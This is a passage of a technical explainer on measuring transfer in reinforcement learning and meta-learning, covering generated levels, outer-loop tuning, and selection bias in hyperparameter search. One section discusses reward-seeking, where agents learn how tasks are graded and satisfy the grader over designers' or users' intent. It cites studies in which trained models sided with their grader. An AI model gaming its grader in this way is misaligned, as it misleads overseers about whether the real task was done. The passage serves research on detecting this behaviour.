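The training program can also generate new levels instead of choosing among existing ones. Garcin and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent sees only the squares next to it and has to find a goal. In the 512 training levels, green moss was more common near the goal and orange lava was more common far from it, so a good agent would follow the moss. Several established methods generated levels to challenge the agent without preserving this pattern. Their agents did well on the generated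 levels but poorly on the ones the researchers cared about.

This problem did not show up in the generalisation gap, because these agents did badly on both the original training levels and the test levels. Garcin and colleagues suggest also comparing the agent's score on the levels it practised on, including invented ones, with its score on the original set. A large difference means that the practice levels have drifted away from the intended task.

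The paper's own method trains a second neural network to imitate the original levels and generates new ones by blending pairs of them. It also keeps many original levels in training and discards invented levels that the agent has never solved. On 200 held-out levels, its agents scored 1.25 times as high as the next best method's. On layouts with nine times the area, they solved more than twice as many levels as the runner-up's. These results come from three training runs in one simple environment, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

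A team with a small transfer suite might want to enlarge it in the same way, by training a network to imitate the existing levels, but the network would also copy accidental patterns. The levels alone don't show which patterns are intentional, like the moss clue in the 512 levels, and which are mistakes, like the exit's position in 20 mazes that all have exits to the north. A network that learns to imitate those mazes will produce more with north exits. Someone has to decide which patterns to keep and which to vary before the program generates levels.

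### Language-model agents and the limits of variety

Language-model agents now also train on generated tasks, and their training scores call for the same caution. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes training on several families of generated environments. Average reward rose from 0.41 to 0.90 on inventory planning, from 0.15 to 0.90 on routing, and from almost zero to 0.47 on negotiation. The paper states that these gains could come from fitting the training instances, and its evidence of transfer comes from held-out tests.

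The CoinRun numbers probably don't carry over to agents built on language models. A language model already has a lot of skill from its training on text, so a few tasks might be enough to bring out an existing ability. But it can also store a lot of detail about the tasks it practises. To find out how many environments a particular model needs, someone would have to train copies of it on sets of different sizes, as OpenAI did with CoinRun.

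The benefits of more variety come with a risk as well as a cost. Training in varied environments reinforces any strategy that works in many of them, and the skill the designers want is only one of those. An agent could instead learn to work out how each task is scored and then do whatever scores well, which researchers call *reward-seeking*.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, uses similar reasoning to hypothesize that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

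Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, split evenly between environments. With 10 environments, it gets 1,000 attempts at the tricks specific to each one. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10, but it can still practise a strategy that works everywhere up to 10,000 times. Memorised solutions are at the same disadvantage as environment-specific tricks, which is why variety helped in CoinRun.

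The post explores the idea with a simplified mathematical model. In each attempt, the simulated agent either reasons about how to get reward or tackles the task directly. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. Adding environments led to more reward-seeking, as long as reasoning about reward gave some advantage on average and carried over at least as well as direct skills did. When reward-seeking was rarer at the start, it needed more environments to become dominant.

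Neither condition is guaranteed. One commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. If solving problems properly works as well as studying the grader, the model gives no particular reason to expect variety to favour studying the grader. The post's author also calls some of the assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly never makes the agent better at it when it is reasoning about reward.

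Experiments on real models have given mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Both studies compared models by amount of training, so neither tested whether more varied training leads to more reward-seeking.

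If the hypothesis is right, a reward-seeking agent could pass every kind of held-out task discussed so far, including new seeds, changed settings and tasks by unfamiliar designers, as long as it could work out how each was scored. To catch it, a team needs some held-out tasks where an agent can score well without doing what the designers intended. For a coding agent, these might be tasks whose automatic tests would accept a program that ignores part of the written instructions. The team would then have to read the programs itself, because the automatic score would be the same whether or not a program followed all the instructions.

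## Rewarding a learning rule for transfer

A team can also keep the transfer tasks out of the agent's own training and give the scores to an outer loop, which uses them to tune a learning rule (the procedure that turns experience into changes in the agent's weights), an intrinsic reward such as a bonus for exploring, or a prompt. The outer loop repeats four steps:

1. Pick a version of the rule, reward or prompt. Call it $\phi$.
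2. Train a new agent with $\phi$. This training is the *inner loop*.
3. Measure the agent's score on the transfer tasks.
4. Change $\phi$ in a way that should raise the score, discard the agent and go back to step 2.

With $N$ transfer tasks, the outer loop searches for

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[S_i(\phi)\big]$$

where $S_i(\phi)$ is the score on task $i$ of an agent trained with $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the luck involved in training. The team wants a $\phi$ that works on tasks outside these $N$, but only these $N$ appear in the formula.

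In another common design, a new agent trains on each transfer task from scratch and is scored on how well it learns that task. The agent transfers nothing from earlier tasks, so $\phi$ has to carry over from the tasks used to tune it to other tasks.

In both designs, each transfer task is one training example for the outer loop. Even if an agent plays a game for millions of steps, those steps only show how well $\phi$ worked on that one game. A suite of 20 tasks is therefore a training set of 20 examples, and the outer loop can overfit to it, as with any small training set.

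Suppose the team with the 20 north-exit mazes tunes an exploration bonus this way, without ever training its agents on those mazes. A bonus for moving north would raise every agent's score, so the outer loop would probably find it, and each new agent would then learn to go north.

### Using adaptation speed to find causes

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses an outer loop to work out which of two variables causes the other. In its example, rain causes people to open umbrellas, but this can't be determined from a single season's records because two opposite models fit them equally well. One model stores how often it rains, and how often umbrellas are open when it is raining and when it is dry. The reversed model stores how often umbrellas are open, and how often it is raining when they are open and when they are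 closed.

The difference shows when something changes. Suppose it rains 20% of the time, and a given umbrella is open 90% of the time in rain and 10% in dry weather. Then a wet season raises the chance of rain to 60%, while people's habits stay the same.

| Model | Stored number | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain causes umbrellas | chance of rain | 20% | 60% |
| | umbrella open, if raining | 90% | 90% |
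| | umbrella open, if dry | 10% | 10% |
| Umbrellas cause rain | chance of an open umbrella | 26% | 58% |
| | raining, if umbrella open | 69% | 93% |
| | raining, if umbrella closed | 3% | 14% |

The correct model has to relearn one number, and the reversed model three. With $N$ possible values per variable instead of two, the counts are $N-1$ and $N^2-1$, or 9 and 99 for ten values. Bengio and colleagues argue that the correct model should therefore need fewer examples to adapt, and they turn this into a score.

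After a change, both models see new examples one at a time and update their numbers after each. Let $L_{A\to B}$ be the product of the probabilities that the first model gave to each example just before learning from it, and let $L_{B\to A}$ be the same for the reversed model. A model that adapts quickly predicts the later examples well, so its product is larger. The outer loop holds a belief $p$, between 0 and 1, that $A$ causes $B$, and it adjusts $p$ to reduce

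$$\mathcal{R} = -\log\big[\,p\,L_{A\to B} + (1-p)\,L_{B\to A}\,\big].$$

This is the *meta-transfer objective*. In practice the outer loop tunes a number $\gamma$, with $p = \sigma(\gamma) = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$, and the slope has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \gamma} = \sigma(\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log L_{A\to B} - \log L_{B\to A}.$$

If $p$ starts at 0.5 and the first model outperforms the second by $\Delta = 2$ in an episode, then $\sigma(\gamma+\Delta)$ is 0.88, and the update moves $p$ part of the way from 0.5 to 0.88. Each episode of adaptation is one training example for $\gamma$. Over many episodes, $p$ goes to 1 if the first model does better on average and to 0 if it does worse.

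In simulations where the cause changed, the belief rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 within 500 episodes, both for variables with 10 values and for those with 100. The two models differed most in the first 10 to 20 examples of an episode. After enough examples they predicted equally well, so a score taken after long adaptation would have shown no difference. Limiting the agent's practice on each transfer task may therefore help the transfer score reflect structure.

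The researchers also tried a case where the learner sees only two mixtures of the causal variables. The outer loop tuned $\gamma$ and an angle for separating the variables, and it found a correct angle. They call this the simplest possible version of the problem, since the learner had only one angle to find.

The weak point of the method is the assumption that the correct model adapts faster.

### When the wrong model adapts faster

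Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* and found that it can fail. Counting the numbers that must change is not a rigorous argument, because the standard guarantees for gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps) depend mostly on how far the numbers have to move, not on how many must change.

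The paper measures this as a squared distance $\delta$ between the model's parameters before the change and the best parameters after it. The parameters are log-probabilities, shifted so that each set averages zero. For variables with $K$ possible values, Le Priol and colleagues prove that when the cause changes,

$$\delta_{\text{reversed}} \ge K\,\delta_{\text{correct}}.$$

The correct model then has a large advantage. When the effect changes, either model can be closer. We can apply their measure to the umbrella example. Suppose there is a gale instead of a wet season, and people keep umbrellas open only 10% of the time whatever the weather.

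| What changes | Correct model | Reversed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain rises from 20% to 60% | 1 number, distance 1.6 | 3 numbers, distance 4.1 |
| Umbrella use falls to 10% in all weather | 1 number, distance 9.7 | 3 numbers, distance 5.5 |

In the gale, the correct model still has only one number to relearn, but that number has to fall from 90% to 10%. The reversed model has three numbers to relearn, but each changes by less, and the total distance is shorter. An outer loop trained on many gales would therefore probably favor the reversed model, in which umbrellas cause rain.

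Distance only sets an upper limit on how slowly a model adapts, so Le Priol and colleagues also ran simulations, using variables with 20 values. Shorter distances went with faster adaptation. In the kind of data used in the 2019 paper, the reversed model adapted faster when the effect changed. The correct model adapted faster when the cause changed, and by a larger margin, so it was still faster on average over an even mixture of the two. In a second kind of data, where the causal direction could not be inferred beforehand, the correct model had only a slight lead after changes to the cause. Changes to the effect favoured neither model, but they produced errors large enough to hide this lead.

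More transfer tasks of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, because each one would push the outer loop the same way. The team has to know what its transfer tasks change, or at least include several kinds of change. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) proposes a faster method that skips the adaptation and compares how much each model's conditional probabilities differ before and after the change. But this method also assumes that the change affects the cause and not the link from cause to effect.

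### Searching for a curiosity reward

An outer loop can also search for an intrinsic reward. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for small programs that compute a bonus reward at each step from an agent's experience. A standard learning algorithm trains the agent on the bonus, and the outer loop scores the program by how well the agent then performs.

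Testing tens of thousands of programs on hard tasks would have taken decades of computing, so the researchers searched in one environment that needed little computing, a small grid world seen as an image. They scored each program by the number of different squares the agent visited. They allowed programs of up to seven operations and removed duplicates and obviously useless ones, which left about 52,000. They tried half of these, starting with those that resembled earlier successes. The search took 13 GPU-days.

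The best program has five operations. It trains a small network to predict the agent's action from what the agent observes after acting, then applies the same network to what the agent observed before acting. The agent gets a large bonus when the two predictions differ a lot. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of this idea, which the researchers believe is new.

They then tested the 2,000 best programs on two different tasks, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a two-link arm. These tasks use lists of numbers instead of images as input and last 15 to 20 times as long. More than 90% of the programs that had done significantly well in the grid world did well on each new task. Finally, they tested the top 16 on two simulated walking robots, Ant and Hopper. The table gives a range of one standard deviation around each group's average reward.

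| Source of the bonus | Ant | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Found by search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published, designed by people | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs found by search clearly beat the trivial bonuses and roughly matched the published ones. The researchers had used the spacecraft task to choose the formula that combines the bonus with the task's ordinary reward, so that task was not fully held out. The formula relies mostly on the bonus early in training and on the ordinary reward later. The results on the robots are better evidence, though each program had only two runs per robot.

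Surprisingly, a search on one task found rewards that worked on four others. The limit on program size probably explains part of this. Choosing one program out of 52,000 conveys less than 16 bits, too few to encode a map of the grid world. The programs also contain networks that start untrained and learn from the agent's current environment, so little carries over from the old task.

Searching in the grid world takes little compute, but a program that helps only over a long task would score poorly there, and the search would discard it. Alet and colleagues accept this because they want programs that work everywhere. A small reward can also fail in situations that the search never included, as Metoyer's 12-number reward did with the free reset.

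### Meta-overfitting in learned optimisers

In *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022) recorded meta-overfitting as it happened. An *optimiser* is the part of a training program that decides how far to move each weight at each step. People usually write optimisers by hand, but an outer loop can tune a small neural network to do the job. One network in this study had 197 parameters.

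The outer loop tuned the optimiser on a single task, training a simple network to recognise pictures of clothing. During tuning, the researchers also measured how well the optimiser trained a different kind of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At first the optimiser improved on both tasks, until it beat the best hand-designed optimisers on each. After that it kept improving on the clothing pictures but got worse on CIFAR-10. The paper plots two runs, and both show this pattern, although the results are noisy.

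A team watching only the clothing score would have continued and ended up with a worse general-purpose optimiser. Using CIFAR-10 to decide when to stop would have avoided this but made CIFAR-10 part of the feedback suite.

The researchers found the same problem in a hand-designed optimiser with eight adjustable settings. They simulated teams that tried different numbers of random combinations of these settings and kept the best combination for the clothing task. With more tries, the chosen settings became worse at two of the four other tasks but kept improving on CIFAR-10 and a language task.

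Eight settings can't store much about a set of pictures, so memorisation is unlikely to be the problem here. More probably, the outer loop found settings that suit the clothing task, such as a particular learning speed, and other tasks need different ones. With a single tuning task, the score doesn't show whether a setting helps in general or only on that task.

RL², a method from 2016, puts far more into $\phi$. Its outer loop trains a whole network with a memory. The network plays several episodes in the same environment with its weights fixed, and improves by using its memory of what happened. In 2019 Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber introduced MetaGenRL and compared it with RL². RL² did well on environments similar to those it was trained on, but poorly on very different ones.

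MetaGenRL's outer loop tunes only a *loss function*, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training, and ordinary agents then use it to learn from scratch. Alet and colleagues point out that this learned formula doesn't take the agent's observations as input, which they consider a weakness because a reward for exploring has to depend on where the agent is. Leaving out observations also gives the formula less room to store facts about particular environments, which may be one reason it transferred better.

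These results are several years old and come from small tasks, often only one or two per outer loop. Later projects have used many more tasks.

### DiscoRL: when test games become training games

Oh et al. (2025), at Google DeepMind, used an outer loop to find a complete reinforcement learning rule, which they call DiscoRL. A neural network replaces the equations people normally write. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss function that the agent learns from. The agent also makes extra predictions with no initial meaning, and the outer loop can find a use for them.

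Many agents learn at once using the same rule, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how a small change to the rule would have affected their performance, then changes the rule in the direction that helps. Researchers can then use the final rule to train new agents in other environments.

The first version, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. The researchers tested it, without further tuning, on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both to the training set and made a second version, Disco103 (57 + 16 + 30 = 103). This changed what each set of games could show:

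| Environments | For Disco57 | For Disco103 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 Atari games | training | training |
| Procgen (16 games) | test | training |
| DMLab-30 (30 tasks) | test | training |
| Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban | test | test |

Disco103's results on Procgen don't show whether the rule works on unfamiliar games, so the researchers tested both versions on three new ones: Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes).

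Oh and colleagues argue that the larger training set was worth this drawback. They report that the rule became stronger as the number, variety and complexity of its training environments grew. It also worked in environments with very different observations and actions, and for agents much larger than those used to discover it. Testing both versions on the same three games is the right way to look for a broader rule, because neither version had trained on them.

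But that comparison can't fully explain an improvement, because Disco103 had more environments than Disco57 and harder ones, and the researchers say the total amount of experience matters too. To separate these causes, someone would have to train one rule on 103 Atari-like games and another on 103 varied ones, with equal experience. Three games are also a small sample of the environments where people might want to use the rule.

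The trained version of Disco103 is public. Anyone who compares it with another algorithm on Procgen should treat the result as a training score, even if every agent is new and plays only new levels, because the rule itself may have adapted to Procgen's 16 games.

### DiscoGen: tuning a prompt on 1 to 30 tasks

DiscoRL compared two training sets that differed in several ways. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (2026), Goldie, Wang and colleagues changed only the number of tasks.

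DiscoGen produces research problems for language-model agents. In a typical task, the agent writes one part of a machine-learning program, such as the loss function for an image classifier, and can test its ideas on some datasets. DiscoGen then runs the finished program on datasets the agent has never seen. This distinguishes algorithms that work in general from those that work only on the datasets used to develop them.

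DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, but they are less varied than that number suggests. Each combination of which parts of a program the agent must write and which datasets are known, hidden or unused counts as a separate task. One of its 14 research areas, continual learning, offers 6,696 tasks built from only three datasets. Another, in which several agents learn together, accounts for 98% of the total. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing a research area first and then a task within it, so that the largest area doesn't dominate.

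In the prompt experiment, the agent used DeepSeek-V3.2, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the agent's prompt 30 times to improve its results on the hidden datasets. The second model received the agent's results on both the known and the hidden datasets, so the hidden datasets were hidden only from the agent and served as training data for the outer loop.

The researchers ran the process with 1, 5, 10 and 30 different tasks, using 30 rewrites each time. They drew all the tasks from ten of the research areas and left the other four out of the tuning. They then tested the four finished prompts on DiscoBench, a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks chosen by hand for evaluation.

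The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess. They depend on how often one prompt's results beat another's, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The table gives the ratings on hidden datasets, with 95% intervals.

| Tasks used for tuning | Familiar research areas | Held-out research areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 965 (940 to 990) | 983 (954 to 1011) |
| 5 | 978 (955 to 1002) | 994 (966 to 1022) |
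| 10 | 991 (967 to 1014) | 1000 (973 to 1028) |
| 30 | 1067 (1042 to 1093) | 1024 (995 to 1052) |

In the familiar areas, the prompt tuned on 30 tasks was the best, and its interval doesn't overlap with any other. The first three intervals overlap heavily, so the steady rise from 1 to 10 tasks could be chance.

In the held-out areas the ratings rise in the same order, but all four intervals overlap. The prompt tuned on 30 tasks leads the prompt tuned on one by 41 points, which is equivalent to winning about 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the familiar areas. The difference could still be real, and the consistent order is mildly encouraging. But the intervals come from resampling the comparisons between prompts, so they don't show how much a prompt might vary if the researchers repeated the tuning. Results from four research areas also provide little evidence about a fifth.

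Some of the improvement may come from fewer failed attempts, because the ratings penalise attempts that produce no working program. In the held-out areas, the share of successful attempts rose from 65.0% with one task to 72.4% with ten, and was 72.3% with 30.

The prompts are easier to interpret than the ratings. The single tuning task involved four small Atari-style games, and the agent could practise on two of them, Breakout and Freeway. The resulting prompt dealt mostly with the agent's scores in Breakout and told it to maintain its performance in Freeway. That advice is useless to an agent working on greenhouse gas forecasts. The prompt tuned on 30 tasks gave broader advice about machine learning and how to look for new algorithms.

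The choice of scoring datasets also mattered. In the familiar areas, on datasets that the agent could experiment with, the prompts tuned on 1, 5, 10 and 30 tasks were rated 955, 1063, 935 and 1047. A team that used only those ratings would have picked the five-task prompt and found no pattern in the number of tasks.

The agents' own algorithms showed a similar weakness. Some of their programs failed on the hidden datasets because the agent had hard-coded the exact dimensions of the data it practised on. Goldie and colleagues separately rated algorithms from three models against standard ones written by people, counting only successful attempts. The standard algorithms scored 31 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2's on the known datasets and 155 points higher on the hidden ones. The researchers call their results signs of meta-overfitting, though GPT-OSS 120B, one of the other models, did no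 worse on hidden datasets than on known ones. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

Goldie and colleagues held out the four research areas only to test the prompts. For practical use, they recommend tuning on every area to give the agent the widest experience. A team that follows this advice will probably get a better prompt, but DiscoGen will have no unfamiliar areas left to test it on. The DiscoRL researchers made the same trade-off with Procgen and DMLab-30. Goldie and colleagues expect others to contribute new areas, and a team could use each one as a fresh test by trying its finished prompt there before adding the area to the tuning set.

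## Selecting agents and settings by transfer score

Many teams never train on their transfer suite and use its scores only to choose a *checkpoint* (a copy of the agent saved partway through training), a set of *hyperparameters* (settings such as the learning rate, which training does not adjust) or a training method. Such a choice carries too little information to store solutions to the tasks, but luck still inflates the winner's score, and the winner may fit the suite better than it fits other tasks.

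### How far luck inflates the best score

Suppose a team fixes $k$ candidates in advance and tests them all on the same $n$ tasks, which each candidate either passes or fails. Candidate $i$ has a true pass rate $p_i$, its average over all the tasks that the suite's source could have supplied. Its measured score $\hat p_i$ is right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n}$. If the team keeps the candidate $w$ with the highest score, the selection bias is

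$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p_w - p_w\big].$$

Each score is unbiased on its own, but a candidate is more likely to come first when its error is in its favour, so the winner's score is too high on average. The bias is easiest to work out when all the candidates have the same true pass rate $p$. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, then

$$\text{bias} \approx m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

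where $m_k$ is the average size of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The number of tasks usually matters more than the number of candidates. Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the bias by less than a third, while using a quarter as many tasks doubles it.

Suppose 100 agents each pass half of all possible tasks. On 20 tasks, each agent's score has a standard deviation of 11.2 points, so the highest-scoring agent should score about 28 points too high (27 by exact calculation). The team would report a pass rate of nearly 80% for an agent whose true rate is 50%.

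Real candidates usually make correlated errors, because they face the same tasks and often share much of their training. This is especially true of successive checkpoints from one run. Each agent's error has a part shared by all the agents and a part of its own. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it can't change which agent wins, and it averages zero, so it adds no bias. If any two agents' errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the agent's own part is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times that of the whole error, and the bias shrinks by the same factor. For $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is 0.32. At that correlation, two agents with a true pass rate of 50% get different results on only one task in 20, on average.

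| Tasks | Bias, independent errors | Bias, correlation of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 28 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |

Correlation doesn't make the scores themselves more accurate. On 20 tasks, the shared error still has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so an easy suite would make all 100 agents look better than they are.

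In this example, selection doesn't make the agent worse, because every candidate is equally good. In practice, candidates differ and selection helps. Suppose the agents' true pass rates have a standard deviation of $\tau = 5$ points around 50%, and their measurement errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's measured lead over the average agent is real.

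| Tasks | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30.7 points | 5.1 points | 25.6 points |
| 500 | 13.7 points | 11.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 12.6 points | 12.5 points | 0.1 points |

The agent that is actually best of the 100 would lead by about 12.5 points. So selecting on 20 tasks achieves less than half of the possible improvement, but appears to achieve more than twice the possible improvement. With 500 tasks, the team gets most of the improvement and a fairly accurate score.

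These figures hold only if nobody used earlier scores from the suite to design the candidates, which can make the bias much worse.

### Which levels Procgen researchers select on

Procgen's standard protocol has training and test levels but no validation levels, so researchers have to decide for themselves how to choose settings.

Adding validation levels is simple because EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game at once, lets users set the number of levels and the starting level. A team could train on levels 0 to 199, select on levels 200 to 1,199 and test on later ones. Strictly speaking, an agent chosen this way has benefited from more than the 200 levels that the easy protocol allows. To stay within the limit, a team could take its validation levels from those 200 and train on fewer.

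In *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL*, Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021) selected agents by training performance rather than transfer score. Their method, PB2-Mix, trains four agents on a game in parallel. About fifty times during training, it checks for weak agents, replaces them with copies of stronger ones and gives the copies new settings. After training, the researchers ran all four agents on both training and test levels, but reported the test score of the agent that did best in training. PB2-Mix scored 12% higher on average over seven games than an earlier version that chose one of the settings at random.

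The test levels played no part in choosing the agent, so this step added no selection bias to the test scores. But the method may have discarded agents that would have transferred better. Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a fixed set of "validation levels" in future work.

In *ReLU to the Rescue*, Jesson, Lu and colleagues (2024) searched over six settings of their algorithm, VSOP, using a single game, Bossfight, then used the chosen settings on all 16 games. VSOP did significantly better on test levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in eight games, about the same in five and worse in three. The paper doesn't specify whether the search scored settings on Bossfight's 200 training levels or on unseen ones. If it used unseen levels, VSOP's test result on Bossfight is partly a feedback score. The search didn't use the other 15 games.

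Readers cannot judge this from the phrase "tuned on Procgen" alone, so authors need to name both the games and the levels.

### Settings that fit their tuning runs

Reinforcement learning also involves luck in training, because the same settings can produce a good agent in one run and a useless one in the next. The result depends on a random seed that determines, for example, the network's starting weights, and which is separate from the seed that generates a level. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies the main difficulty as statistical, since it is hard to estimate the best performance of a system whose results are random. The standard remedy in supervised learning is cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, but it isn't obvious how to apply it to reinforcement learning.

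*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) measured how well settings chosen on some seeds work on others. One of the tasks was Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link arm. The table shows the average penalty per episode, roughly the number of steps the agent takes, up to a limit of 500. Lower is better. DEHB tries many settings in short runs and continues the promising ones. PB2 is the method that PB2-Mix extends. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs.

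| Search method | Tuned on 1 seed: same seed | Tuned on 1 seed: new seeds | Tuned on 5 seeds: same seeds | Tuned on 5 seeds: new seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEHB | 71 | 341 | 79 | 465 |
| PB2 | 305 | 354 | 229 | 472 |
| Random search | 78 | 137 | 89 | 117 |

The settings that DEHB chose on one seed did almost five times worse on new seeds. Selection bias probably isn't the whole explanation, because averaging over five seeds should have reduced the gap between scores on the tuning seeds and scores on new ones, but for DEHB the gap grew. Eimer and colleagues suggest that scoring each candidate on several seeds makes the search harder. That could explain why DEHB found worse settings, but not why those settings still scored so well on the tuning seeds.

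The same problem appeared in Procgen, where the settings PB2 found for Bigfish did about five times worse on new seeds. Automated tuning was still worthwhile. On three Procgen games, DEHB used at most 64 training runs to find settings that ranked slightly ahead of those other researchers had found by hand with 810 runs.

Eimer and colleagues recommend choosing settings on one group of seeds and reporting results on another, with the same tuning budget for every method. Otherwise, a new method scored on the seeds it was tuned on has an unfair advantage over older ones scored on fresh seeds. Jesson and colleagues followed this advice in some of their simpler environments, tuning on two seeds and testing on 20 others.

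Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how often noisy tuning leads to a wrong conclusion. They ran four algorithms 250 times with every combination of settings in six small environments, which gave them a reliable ranking. They then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned each algorithm separately for each environment with fewer runs. With three runs per combination, 47% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly on Acrobot. This fell to 22% with 30 runs and 1% with 100.

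Their proposed benchmark requires each algorithm to use the same settings everywhere:

1. Run every combination of settings a few times in each environment.
2. Convert each score to a common scale, the share of all recorded results in that environment that it beats.
3. Keep the combination with the highest average across environments.
4. Run that combination many more times in each environment, and report only those results.

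With only three runs per combination in step 1, all 10,000 simulated uses of the benchmark produced the correct overall ranking. Averaging over six environments removes much of the noise, and the new runs in step 4 remove the bias from picking the highest score. But these runs use the same six environments, so they don't show whether the settings would work in others.

When Patterson and colleagues chose settings on only two of the six environments, the rankings varied widely, even with 100 runs per combination. This is a reason for caution about tuning on one Procgen game, although Procgen's games may be more alike than these environments. A poorly chosen tuning game would usually make a method look worse on the other games, so it is unlikely to explain VSOP's good results.

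### Selecting on the test domain

A winner can also score well because someone chose its settings to suit the test. Research on image classifiers measures this effect more directly than any of the game studies. In *domain generalisation*, a classifier trains on several kinds of image, called *domains*, such as photographs and sketches, and then classifies images from a domain it wasn't trained on, such as cartoons.

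Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tried nine training methods on seven datasets. For each method and test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings and compared three rules for choosing one:

- **Training domains:** keep the settings that do best on held-back images from the training domains.
- **Leave one domain out:** train without each training domain in turn, test on the missing one, and keep the settings with the best average.
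- **Test domain:** keep the settings that do best on a sample of images from the test domain itself.

The table gives the percent accuracy of ordinary training and of IRM, a method that looks for features that work equally well in every domain. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit is a clue to the answer, but what the colour indicates changes between domains.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
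| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Which method looks better depends on the selection rule. IRM trails ordinary training by a point when researchers select on the training domains, but comes out slightly ahead when they select on the test domain. Selecting on the test domain also raises IRM's score on Colored MNIST by 18 points without any change to the method.

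The researchers chose settings on 20% of the test domain's images and calculated the final score on the other 80%, so this gain is not selection bias and would hold up on more images from the same domain. The chosen settings suit that domain, but someone facing an unknown domain couldn't have chosen them this way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore don't accept selection on the test domain as a valid benchmark. They ask researchers to label such results clearly and to limit access to the test domain. In their own experiments, they allowed 20 evaluations on the test domain per search, one for each combination of settings, and always used the final checkpoint.

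The averages depend heavily on Colored MNIST. Without it, ordinary training scores 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7 under the three rules, in the table's order. Most of the remaining advantage of selecting on the test domain comes from one dataset of wildlife photographs, where it raises the score from 47.2 to 52.7. So access to the test domain helps a lot when selecting on the training domains would lead to the wrong settings, and very little otherwise.

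*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes the compromise of reserving a separate domain for selection alone. The maze team's feedback suite by designers A, B and C serves this purpose, leaving D, E and F for the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) instead recommends that researchers who select on test domains use several at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit them all. In its experiments, adding test domains reduced the advantage of selecting on them over ordinary selection.

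### How often tuning picks a worse candidate

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice, as the 100 equal agents show. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often the choice itself gets worse. A typical search keeps a current leader and replaces it whenever another candidate gets a better validation score. *Overtuning* means that one of the earlier leaders was truly better than the final one. The researchers express the loss as a fraction of the improvement that the search had found:

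$$\frac{\text{best leader's true score} - \text{final leader's true score}}{\text{best leader's true score} - \text{first leader's true score}}$$

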